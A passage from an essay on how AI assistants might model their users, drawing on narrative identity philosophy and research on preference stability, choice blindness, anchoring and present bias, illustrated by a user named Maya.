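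Life stories are less fixed than the word "identity" suggests. When McAdams and colleagues (2006) asked students for the key scenes in their lives again after three months, the students chose the same scenes less than a third of the time, although the emotional tone and complexity of their accounts were more stable. An assistant that recorded Maya's life story in January would have only one version of it, and she might choose different scenes by April.

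### What to record about a goal

If these accounts are roughly right, a user model should store a goal together with the user's reasons for it. The gardener example shows why, since what he is doing depends on what would make him stop. Similarly, news of hospital layoffs matters much more to Maya's plan if her reason for it is job security. Under the articulation constraint, Maya should supply that reason herself. An assistant may notice that she shops after talking to her mother, and it may be right about the cause. But if Maya has never noticed the pattern, she hasn't adopted it as an aim, and the assistant shouldn't record it as one.

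The record should also show where the goal fits in a larger project. Maya asked to be argued out of purchases so that she can save for training that leads to a job. If she gives up on the job, the assistant can see which other entries may no longer serve a purpose and ask her about them.

Finally, the record should include what would count as abandoning the goal. A log of purchases can show that spending went up, but not whether the user has had a setback or given up. In January Maya might have said that an expensive month would mean nothing, but that letting the application deadline pass would mean she had given up. Few people can say this precisely in advance, so an assistant may have to wait until the user seems to have given up and then ask.

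Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose personal agents that would use such records. In one of their examples, a work trip conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The agent looks for a later departure before it touches the calendar, and if neither commitment can move, it asks the user. Wu and colleagues also want agents to infer a user's values and trade-offs from behavior. That is riskier, because the same behavior can fit more than one story, as Maya's does:

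| What the assistant has | Maya as a future nurse having a hard winter | Maya as a daughter leaving her mother's plan |
|---|---|---|
| January message | A decision, with a request for help in keeping to it | An attempt to want what her mother wanted |
| Fourteen late orders | Lapses, or simply dinner after a shift | Early signs that she no longer saw a reason to save |
| June message | Discouragement that may pass | The moment she says what had been going on |

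In March, both stories satisfy Schechtman's constraints. Maya could tell either one sincerely, and neither contradicts her purchase history. Other facts would help to decide between them, such as whether she was still saving money or had sent for application forms. Without them, an assistant that chose a story for her would be guessing at her state of mind. Models have been poor at inferring that from digital traces. *Situation Graph Prediction for User Perspective Modeling* (Shin, Alirezaie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on synthetic emails, chats and other records from 75 situations in the life of a fictional marketing analyst. After scores were adjusted for the number of possible answers, all three models were better at recovering surface facts, such as who was there and when, than her feelings. Showing them worked examples improved their overall scores but widened the gap.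 The models are now old, and the study tested emotions, not goals, so it is only weak evidence about what a current assistant could infer.

In June, Maya adopts the second story. She is better placed than anyone else to judge it, but she could be wrong. She may have been sincere about nursing in January and since found an explanation that makes it easier to leave.

### Strawson's objection

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Strawson argues that philosophers have based a theory of human nature on their own temperaments. He rejects both the psychological claim that people ordinarily experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they need to do so to live well or to be fully persons.

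Strawson mainly argues that people differ in how they experience themselves over time. *Diachronic* people naturally think of the self they are now as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. *Episodic* people don't, although they know they are the same human being throughout. Strawson considers himself Episodic. He remembers the water rushing up as he fell out of a boat, but has no sense that it happened to the self who is now remembering it. He takes no interest in what he has made of his life.

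Being Episodic needn't involve a bad memory or a shallow character. John Updike had a powerful memory and still felt that he was always just beginning. Montaigne claimed to remember almost nothing, yet thought himself better at friendship than at anything else. The past shapes Episodic people much as practice shapes musicians, who can play well without recalling their practice sessions. If such lives can go well, the ethical claim wrongly implies that healthy people lack something. Strawson observes that on the strong form of Schechtman's view, "I am not really a person."

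Strawson also thinks that storytelling damages self-knowledge, because people smooth and improve their past each time they retell it. He cites research suggesting that every conscious recall alters the memory. These changes don't always come from vanity. At the Watergate hearings, John Dean described his conversations with President Nixon in detail. Tapes later showed that he was right about each man's basic position but wrong about what they had said, and there was little sign that the errors served him. Strawson grants that someone could tell a life story without falsifying it, but thinks this rarely happens.

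Both objections apply to assistants. An Episodic user who opened a profile and found a ten-year arc of personal growth might feel that it described somebody else. And a system that keeps rewriting a prose account of its user, as ChatGPT now does, retells that person's life far more often than most people would. But Strawson's evidence is his own experience and that of writers and friends he classifies himself. He suspects that Episodic people are a minority, but his essay doesn't show how large.

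### The narrativists' replies

Mackenzie and Poltera answer with Saks's account of psychosis, in which "Random moments of time follow one another" and nothing holds them together. They think a truly Episodic life would be like this. They argue that someone who can make plans and recognize memories as their own already has the sense of a continuing self that Strawson says he lacks. The comparison isn't convincing, because Saks lost the ability to put her experience in order, while Strawson has that ability and just doesn't care to make his ordered experience into a story. Her suffering is evidence that people need the ability, but Strawson never denied that they do.

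Pointing out how little a narrativist has to claim is more effective. Schechtman says that lives are not like novels and that a self-narrative has to respect the facts. In a 2007 reply to Strawson, she distinguished two kinds of narrative. In the first, people recognize that their past actions affect their present rights and responsibilities, and that the present will affect their future. In the second, they also feel close to their past selves. Strawson could have the first without the second. Mackenzie and Poltera go further and allow overlapping and even conflicting fragments instead of requiring a single coherent story.

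These concessions narrow the theory. Strawson had already said that if making coffee counts as a narrative, because you have to do things in the right order, then the psychological claim is true but trivial. Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, a response to Strawson, agrees that people have overstated the claims for narrative and readily identifies with the Episodic person. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson has limited the narrative view without offering a valid alternative.

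Every user has promises, debts and unfinished projects, and an assistant can keep track of these for an Episodic user as well as a Diachronic one. It needn't tell users how their commitments fit into a life story unless they want that.

Mackenzie and Poltera respond to the objection about revision by saying that nobody can access their past without interpreting it. This is true of human memory, but an assistant that keeps Maya's exact words from January can check any later summary against them.

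### Interviews compared with demographic profiles

The closest experiment to a test of the narrative approach measures how well a model can predict people's responses from interviews about their lives. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, beginning with requests such as "Tell me the story of your life" and asking follow-up questions. The participants then answered surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model different kinds of information about each person and told it to answer as that person would.

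According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the 2024 version of the experiment found that agents built from interviews were about 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, against roughly 70% for agents built from demographics. Park and colleagues have since rerun the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5. The new results on a large social survey, as raw accuracy, were:

| Information about the person | Share of answers matched |
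|---|---|
| None (always choosing the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| A short self-written persona | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Short personas and demographics were therefore almost useless for telling individuals apart. Peng and colleagues had raised this problem in 2025 in 19 studies of "digital twins", models that stand in for particular people. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with those people's answers. Park and colleagues reproduced part of the problem. Their demographic agents agreed with an agent that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, but with the person only 61% of the time. Agents given both interviews and surveys agreed with the uninformed agent 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

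This supports giving an assistant a rich account of its user, but it doesn't show that the account has to be a story. Survey answers worked as well as interviews. When the researchers reduced the interviews to bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, and when they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, it was still 67.1%. Most of the value seems to lie in the facts and opinions people mention, not in how they connect them. But the survey didn't ask anyone to interpret a change of plan, where the connections should matter most.

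The agents did worse at predicting economic games. Agents given interviews predicted how people would share or risk money no better than agents given demographics, and no agent did better than guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values and how they understand themselves, but not how these affect what they do when something is at stake. This suggests that a long interview with Maya in January would tell an assistant a lot about her opinions but little about what she will do at 1:40 a.m. with money in her account. Her purchase log is probably a better guide to what she will do then. The experiment covered only two weeks, so it can't show whether a life story helps an assistant understand someone months later.

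### When an AI helps to write the story

An assistant that asks for reasons and summarizes the answers also takes part in telling the user's life story. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human–computer interaction, lists authorship and meaning-making among the areas where this carries risks.

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person from a more constructive point of view. Participants' negative feelings fell by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. Their sense of owning the text fell by 1.93 points, and they rated the new version 1.29 points less true to their current selves, but 0.61 points closer to the person they hoped to be.

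Some participants adopted the new interpretation. One said it had made their thinking more optimistic, and another said that reading it aloud felt like making a commitment. The study had no control group or follow-up, so it can't show whether these changes lasted or how much of the relief came from the rewriting.

Other participants resisted. One changed a sentence in which the AI had them commit to embracing their identity, because they weren't confident enough to say that. Another complained that the rewrite had given a tense account a happy ending and smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep." An assistant that condensed Maya's June message to "excited about a year abroad" would similarly smooth over her remark about her mother.

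## How stable people's preferences and values are

The people whom Park and colleagues surveyed twice changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, but they probably had not changed their minds that often. An assistant that compares Maya's messages from January and June faces the same puzzle, because people's answers can differ for three reasons. *Noise* is random variation that comes from misreading a question, losing concentration or choosing between things one likes about equally. *Context dependence* is a predictable shift in the answer with the situation or the wording. *Real change* means that the person would now answer differently even in the same situation.

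### How noise can look like a change of mind

Suppose Maya prefers trains to buses, but picks the train only 80% of the time when a travel app offers her both. Over two separate trips, the probability that she picks the train and then the bus is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the reverse order is equally likely. Her two choices therefore differ 32% of the time, even though her preference doesn't change.

Suppose that one user in ten switches from preferring trains to preferring buses between the two trips. Someone who has switched makes different choices on the two trips 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Across all users, the share whose choices differ rises only from 32% to 35.6%, and fewer than one in five of those users have changed their preference. A system that treated every difference as a change of mind would usually be wrong.

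Context can produce the same figures. If Maya favors trains by day and buses at night, each 80% of the time, comparing a day with a night gives 68% disagreement, as if she had changed her mind. Only the right comparisons separate the three cases:

| What is going on | Same situation, same week | Different situation, same week | Same situation, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 32% disagree | 32% | 32% |
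| Noise and context dependence | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Noise and a real change | 32% | 32% | 68% |

An assistant's records seldom allow these comparisons. Maya's January message and her noodle orders came in different months, at different times of day, and in answer to different questions. Collecting more data reduces noise, since the majority of five choices on one occasion would disagree with the majority of five on another only about 11% of the time. But it doesn't remove the effect of context, so a hundred orders placed after midnight would be very good evidence only of what Maya wants after midnight.

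How consistently people choose also depends on the options. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee in which people were repeatedly offered a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents. One man always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, his acceptance rate rose with the prize, from 7% to 93%. Such inconsistency is often a sign that two options are close in value, in which case it doesn't much matter which one an assistant picks.

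### Bets that people choose but price lower

The best-known evidence that preferences depend on context comes from asking people about the same bets in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payout. One pair had a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

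In one study, 127 students (73%) asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet over it, although someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for that one. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answering could explain these reversals. They supposed that a proportion *p* of true preferences favored the safe bet in both tasks, and that people misreported their preferences at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under these assumptions, the results determine *p*(1 − *p*), which can't be higher than 0.25. Their three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, all above that limit. Even at the closest value, *p* = 0.5, such errors would make the two kinds of reversal equally common. In the first experiment,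 42.5% of responses combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and 3.1% did the reverse.

They argue that the two tasks draw attention to different things. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually not far enough, so long shots get high prices. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after long individual instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Six still put a higher price on the long shot every time they chose the safe bet. The experimenters then interviewed 11 of the students and pointed out the inconsistency. Six of the 11 changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them. That person could sell them the long shot at the price they had set, swap it for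 the safe bet they preferred, buy the safe bet back for less, and start again. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

Economists were skeptical of preference reversals. Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They expected the reversals to disappear with better incentives and controls, but they persisted. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

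Loomes and Pogrebna have since shown that the reversals largely disappear when the value of each bet to a person is worked out from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. The few that remained were small. When the same people stated prices directly, reversals were common again. So people can be quite consistent when asked in one way and still give conflicting answers when asked in two different ways. An assistant that asked Maya how much a year abroad was worth to her, and separately whether she would rather travel or study, could get answers that ranked the two plans differently without her having changed her mind.

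### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that an irrelevant number could shift how much people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether one of these answers would lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

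The students' rankings were much steadier than their prices. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, not an exact one. If an arbitrary price falls inside the range, they somehow decide whether they would pay it, and their later answers stay consistent with that decision. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average bottle will then pay at least that for a rare one. These answers look like stable preferences, even though they started from an arbitrary price.

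Later work has found a smaller effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the arbitrary number and the price people stated, or 0.21 when the number was openly random, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. At a correlation of 0.21, the number accounts for about 4% of the variation in prices. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results covering judgments of every kind, reports a large effect overall, but a reduced or absent one when the number was random or when participants had incentives. Li and colleagues found no clear effect of incentives, so whether incentives reduce anchoring is unsettled.

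### Defending a choice one didn't make

People in the experiments on bets and prices at least knew what they had said. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people would notice if an experimenter switched their choice. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it.

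Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*.

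Few people care much which of two strangers in photographs is prettier, so in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people in a park to rate statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email appeared to have wanted to permit it. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. People with stronger opinions on an issue noticed more often, but even those who had chosen an end of the scale missed nearly a third of the reversals.

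It is less clear how far such a reversal extends. During a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on political issues to put them in the opposite political camp, and participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations. In a similar study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, participants detected 40%, and nobody who had named a preferred presidential candidate changed their voting intention. People apparently keep poor track of individual answers but hold on to the commitment those answers are supposed to support.

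This is a problem for assistants that let users check their profiles. If Maya read in ChatGPT's summary that she had always wanted to travel, she might agree and give reasons, but her agreement would be weak evidence that the summary was right.

### Do people construct their preferences?

Many psychologists concluded from such results that people often have no stored preference to report, and instead construct one when asked, out of whatever the question brings to mind. This seems to favor modeling a user as a stream of behaviors, because a person model would be recording something that didn't exist until the system asked for it. But the stream model has a problem too, because if a feed's layout helps to construct the preference, a log of clicks partly records the layout.

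The main reply is that these effects shrink when people have practice and are familiar with the goods. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), had people price bets in repeated auctions with feedback and real money. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds most people's bids agreed with their choices. Jonathan Alevy and colleagues (2015) tested anchoring outside the laboratory and found that it changed some buyers' valuations in unfamiliar situations but had no detectable effect on experienced buyers.

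Practice doesn't always work so quickly. In another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, 132 people set prices for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered doing it for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. The difference lasted through nine rounds of pricing, in which people heard the noise whenever the computer accepted their price. But people aren't used to being paid to listen to unpleasant noises, and there was no market price to learn.

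Together, the experiments support a limited version of the thesis. People construct exact values and answers to questions they have never had to face, but their rankings of familiar things are more stable. There may be no fact about whether Maya would pay $20 or $35 for a particular jumper, but that is no reason to doubt that she likes noodles. When she described her January plan, she was reporting an existing preference if she had thought about nursing for years, but she may have constructed one on the spot if the assistant had just asked about her goals and she named the first respectable one.

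### Repeating the same test years later

Laboratory manipulations show how far people's answers can be moved, but not how much they change on their own. To measure that, researchers give the same people the same test again and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scored above average the first time has about a two-in-three chance of doing so again when the correlation is 0.5, and about a three-in-four chance when it is 0.7.

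Kris Kirby (2009) measured how steeply people discount delayed money, or how much less they will accept to get it sooner. Their later discount rates correlated with their first at 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) offered about 1,400 people similar choices, with real payments, in two successive years. The overall pattern of choices stayed the same. Some individuals chose differently the second year, but changes in their income or family circumstances didn't explain why. This stability is compatible with present bias, since a person can favor immediate rewards to the same degree every year.

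How stable risk preferences appear depends heavily on how they are measured. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk preference and retested 109 of the adults six months later. People's descriptions of how much risk they take were considerably more consistent than their choices in gambling games. This may be partly because a description sums up many occasions, while a game samples one. If so, Maya's January statement about her spending could be more reliable than any single order. But a description can also stay the same because the person's self-image hasn't changed, even if their behavior has.

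William Fleeson (2001) had people report several times a day, for two or three weeks, how talkative, organized or anxious they were being. Almost everyone went through nearly the whole range of each trait, yet each person's average hardly moved from one week to another. An assistant may therefore draw different conclusions about Maya from the same events, depending on whether it models her as a stream of behaviors, using her latest behavior, or as a persistent person, using her average.

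Personality traits also drift over longer spans. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 long-term studies of personality. Over intervals of about seven years, the correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at about 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Rodica Damian and colleagues, 2019) compared the traits of 1,795 Americans in high school with their traits 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after a correction for noise in the questionnaires. At 0.31, a teenager who is more sociable than average has about a 60% chance of still being so at retirement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

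A correlation also doesn't reflect changes that everyone shares. If a whole class becomes more conscientious by the same amount, the students' ranking stays the same and the correlation stays high. Damian and colleagues found that average trait levels had moved by about half a standard deviation, mostly toward greater maturity. An assistant needs to know about such changes in its user even if her classmates have changed in the same way.

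Research on values mostly uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires, which ask how much people care about things like security, achievement and helping others. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed almost 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that those who cared more than others about a value at the start mostly still did at the end. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2014) studied police recruits, students starting a degree and Poles moving to Britain, all of whom were going through a large change. In each group, people's values suited their new life from early on, which suggests that their values had partly led them to choose it. Their values then shifted further, especially when more of their life had changed, and this was clearest among the migrants. So Maya's values probably influenced her wish to go abroad, and if she goes, they may shift more in that year than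 in several years at home.

### Forecasting one's own future tastes

Users could tell an assistant which of their preferences will last, but they may be bad at judging this. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported, which Quoidbach and colleagues call the *end of history illusion*. In one test, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, while others said they would pay only $80 to see a concert now by their favorite band from ten years ago.

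The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected to how the study measured predictions. Suppose someone rates her sociability as 4 out of 7, and in ten years is equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. Her best single guess is 4. The researchers would count this as a prediction of no change, and she would seem to have been wrong when her rating moved by a point. But she may know that she will change without knowing in which direction.

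The study also relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. To address this, Quoidbach and colleagues used data from a long-running American study whose members had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were close to the remembered ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because noise alone would make two scores differ even for someone who hadn't changed.

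Ellenberg's objection does not apply to the concert prices, since a person who is unsure about her future tastes should offer less for the ticket. But the prices may also differ because a band people loved ten years ago has got worse. The illusion is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. If Maya tells an assistant that she will always want something, it would be sensible for the assistant to record the wish and treat "always" as a guess.

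### Treatment choices at the end of life

Whether to accept a ventilator or a feeding tube is among the most important choices people make, and they write down their preferences long before they apply. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014) reviewed the studies that had asked patients about such preferences more than once. Typically, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same, and choices to refuse a treatment were more stable than choices to receive one. Preferences were also more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people in better health, and among people who had already done some planning. This fits the evidence on experience, since people who have lived with an illness and talked it over are less likely to be constructing an answer on the spot.

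People can make the remaining changes without noticing. Stefanie Sharman and colleagues (2008) asked older adults about life-sustaining treatments and asked again a year later. Roughly a quarter of their decisions had changed, and in about three quarters of those cases people wrongly remembered having held their new view all along. A patient who can still answer can therefore sincerely say that nothing has changed while contradicting the form on file. Whether the older choice should bind such a patient is a separate, ethical question.

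### Choosing who gets the kidney

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examined how unstable answers affect the models that AI developers fit to them. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 such pairs, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognize. Of 1,410 recruits, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which took place over about a week.

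People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The rate was low for easy pairs, where seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and rose when the facts were more divided between the two patients. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time, as in the example of the trains.

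To look for deeper change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 new pairs. Models from sessions further apart agreed only slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). When the researchers split participants at the median for the stability of their answers and of their models, 147 people were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both.

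People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or working out what they really cared about. Someone training an AI system would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second. As Keswani and colleagues point out, a record of choices doesn't show which one occurred, so people would have to give their reasons.

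Instability made prediction worse. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small, old language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the individually trained networks for every group.

Some of this gap reflects noise in people's answers rather than changing values. If a person picks her preferred patient 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences will be wrong 20% of the time. Noise also makes the fitted models differ between sessions, because each is based on only 60 answers. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group grew as more questions passed after training, which is stronger evidence of real change because constant noise wouldn't cause it. Each repeated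 pair appeared twice within a session, so the study could have estimated how much was noise by comparing those answers with answers from different days, but its main stability score pools them.

The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and a week is too short for most moral change. Still, the study shows that if a developer asks someone about a hard moral choice only once and treats the answer as that person's value, the answer will often be one the person would not repeat a few days later.

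### What lasts, and for how long

The evidence is uneven, but it is good enough for rough estimates:

| Layer | How long it tends to last | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Moods and momentary wants | Hours | Their average over weeks can be very stable |
| Exact prices and answers to unfamiliar questions | Sometimes not even one sitting | Practice and feedback make them steadier |
| Tastes in familiar things | Probably months to years | Few long studies, and people forecast their own tastes poorly |
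| Considered treatment choices | A year or more for most people | A large minority change, often without noticing |
| Personality traits | Many years in adulthood, though only weakly over 50 | Correlations hide changes that everyone shares |
| Basic values | Years | Migration and similar upheavals can shift them |

The most stable layers are also the least specific. Knowing that Maya values security and is fairly conscientious would help an assistant advise her in any year of her life, but both facts fit many careers besides nursing. Her standing goals, which she would most like an assistant to remember, are moderately stable. According to the Department of Education, about a third of American bachelor's degree students who have declared a major change it within three years. At that rate, an assistant could reasonably assume in March that Maya still held the plan she had announced in January,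 but three years later it would need to ask her.

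## Impulses, standing wishes and the idea of a true self

People can do the same thing every night and regret it every morning. Maya's fourteen late orders are too regular to dismiss as noise, but they may be the kind of impulse purchase that in January she asked her assistant to talk her out of.

Economists often attribute such conflicts to *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available immediately, which leads people to reverse their plans when it is time to act on them.

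### The arithmetic of a reversal

Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, give the standard formula for how much a person values, today, a series of experiences spread over time:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the value of today's experience, u₁ of tomorrow's, and so on. The ordinary discount factor, δ, applies once for each day of waiting. The bias factor, β, reduces the value of everything after today by the same proportion, whether it is a day or a year away. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

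Suppose β is 0.6 and there is no other discounting, so δ is 1. The person can have 10 units of enjoyment tomorrow or 15 the day after.

| When the person judges | 10 units on day one | 15 units on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 |
| On day one | 10 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 |

Today the person plans to wait for the 15. When day one arrives, they take the 10, although the rewards haven't changed and the person has learned nothing new. Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal, because bringing both rewards a day closer raises their values by the same proportion, so the 15 is still worth more.

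With a β of 0.6, the person reverses whenever the later reward is larger than the earlier one but less than 1.67 times as large (1 ÷ 0.6), so they would have waited for 17. Estimates of β vary widely. Ericson and Laibson report one of about 0.5 from household finances, and two from a single experiment, 0.89 for choices about effort and 0.97 for choices about money. With a β of 0.89, the person would wait for the 15 and reverse only if the later reward were less than about 12% larger. An assistant therefore can't assume that its user is equally impulsive about everything.

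People also differ in whether they expect the reversal. Someone who wrongly expects to be patient tomorrow has no reason to ask for help today. Maya did ask, which suggests she knew something about her own habits.

### Films for later and snacks for now

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose films to watch on different days, either all at once or one at a time. People picked more highbrow films when they chose all at once, which meant choosing mostly for later days. According to The Washington Times (2010), most participants included *Schindler's List* among their three films, but most didn't choose it for the first day. Present bias may not fully explain this, because people who chose all at once also picked a more varied set, and some may have added a serious film for variety.

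Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept a ranked list of films, had three at home at a time, and could hold them as long as they liked without a late fee. Milkman and colleagues used volunteers' ratings to score films by how far people felt they *should* watch them rather than *wanted* to. Customers held the "should" films longer. The model predicted that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half (17%) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

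Some customers also returned two films in the reverse of the order they had ranked them. This happened in 13.3% of cases when the higher-ranked film was more of a "should" than the other, and in 11.3% when it was less of one. The difference fits present bias, but it is small, and most of the reversals probably had some other cause. When the researchers asked 121 other people why they had done this, 64.5% said the "want" film had been more appealing at the time. Another 31.4% said they were saving the "should" film until they were in the mood for it, which may be sensible.

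The snack study separates an immediate reward from a passing appetite more cleanly. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in a week, and asked them to choose between fruit and things like chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. They also knew which of those times the snack would arrive. A week later, the experimenters came back and, without having warned anyone, let people choose again. The shares choosing an unhealthy snack, worked out from the numbers who switched, were:

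| Hunger at the first choice | Hunger at delivery | Chosen a week ahead | Chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 54% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

About 70 of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Noise would have produced roughly as many switches in each direction. Unforeseen hunger can't explain the whole change either, because people who were equally hungry both times, or equally full, also switched.

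But people's plans also depended on how hungry they were when they made them. Among people whose snack would arrive after lunch, 44% of those who planned while hungry chose something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who planned while full. A choice made in advance avoids the pull of an immediate reward, but it still reflects the state the person was in when they made it. Maya's January message may also have reflected a temporary influence, such as a bank statement she had just read.

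### Is the planner the real person?

One could conclude that the self who planned to eat the apple was the real one and that the chocolate bar was a mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) adopt this view in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which models online platforms and gives the user's "actual" preferences to a far-sighted self. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman were more cautious and ended by asking which way of choosing films came closer to what people "really" want.

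Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" implies a mistake. They also describe *temptation models*, in which someone can make the same reversal without any change in their preferences. In these models, a person's well-being depends on the options they turn down as well as the one they take. Someone may want fruit next week if chocolate won't be there, but want chocolate if it will, because resisting it would be unpleasant. They can hold both preferences all week, and their choice depends on whether chocolate is available.

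If Maya has present bias, an assistant's offer of noodles before she asks makes a difference only if she accepts it. If she is tempted, the offer can leave her worse off even when she refuses, because refusing takes effort.

The immediate choice is also not always the indulgent one. Ericson and Laibson point out that, by the same formula, people who love the physical sensation of exercise would exercise too much, even though their far-sighted plan would be to spend more time on the sofa.

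### Frankfurt's desires about desires

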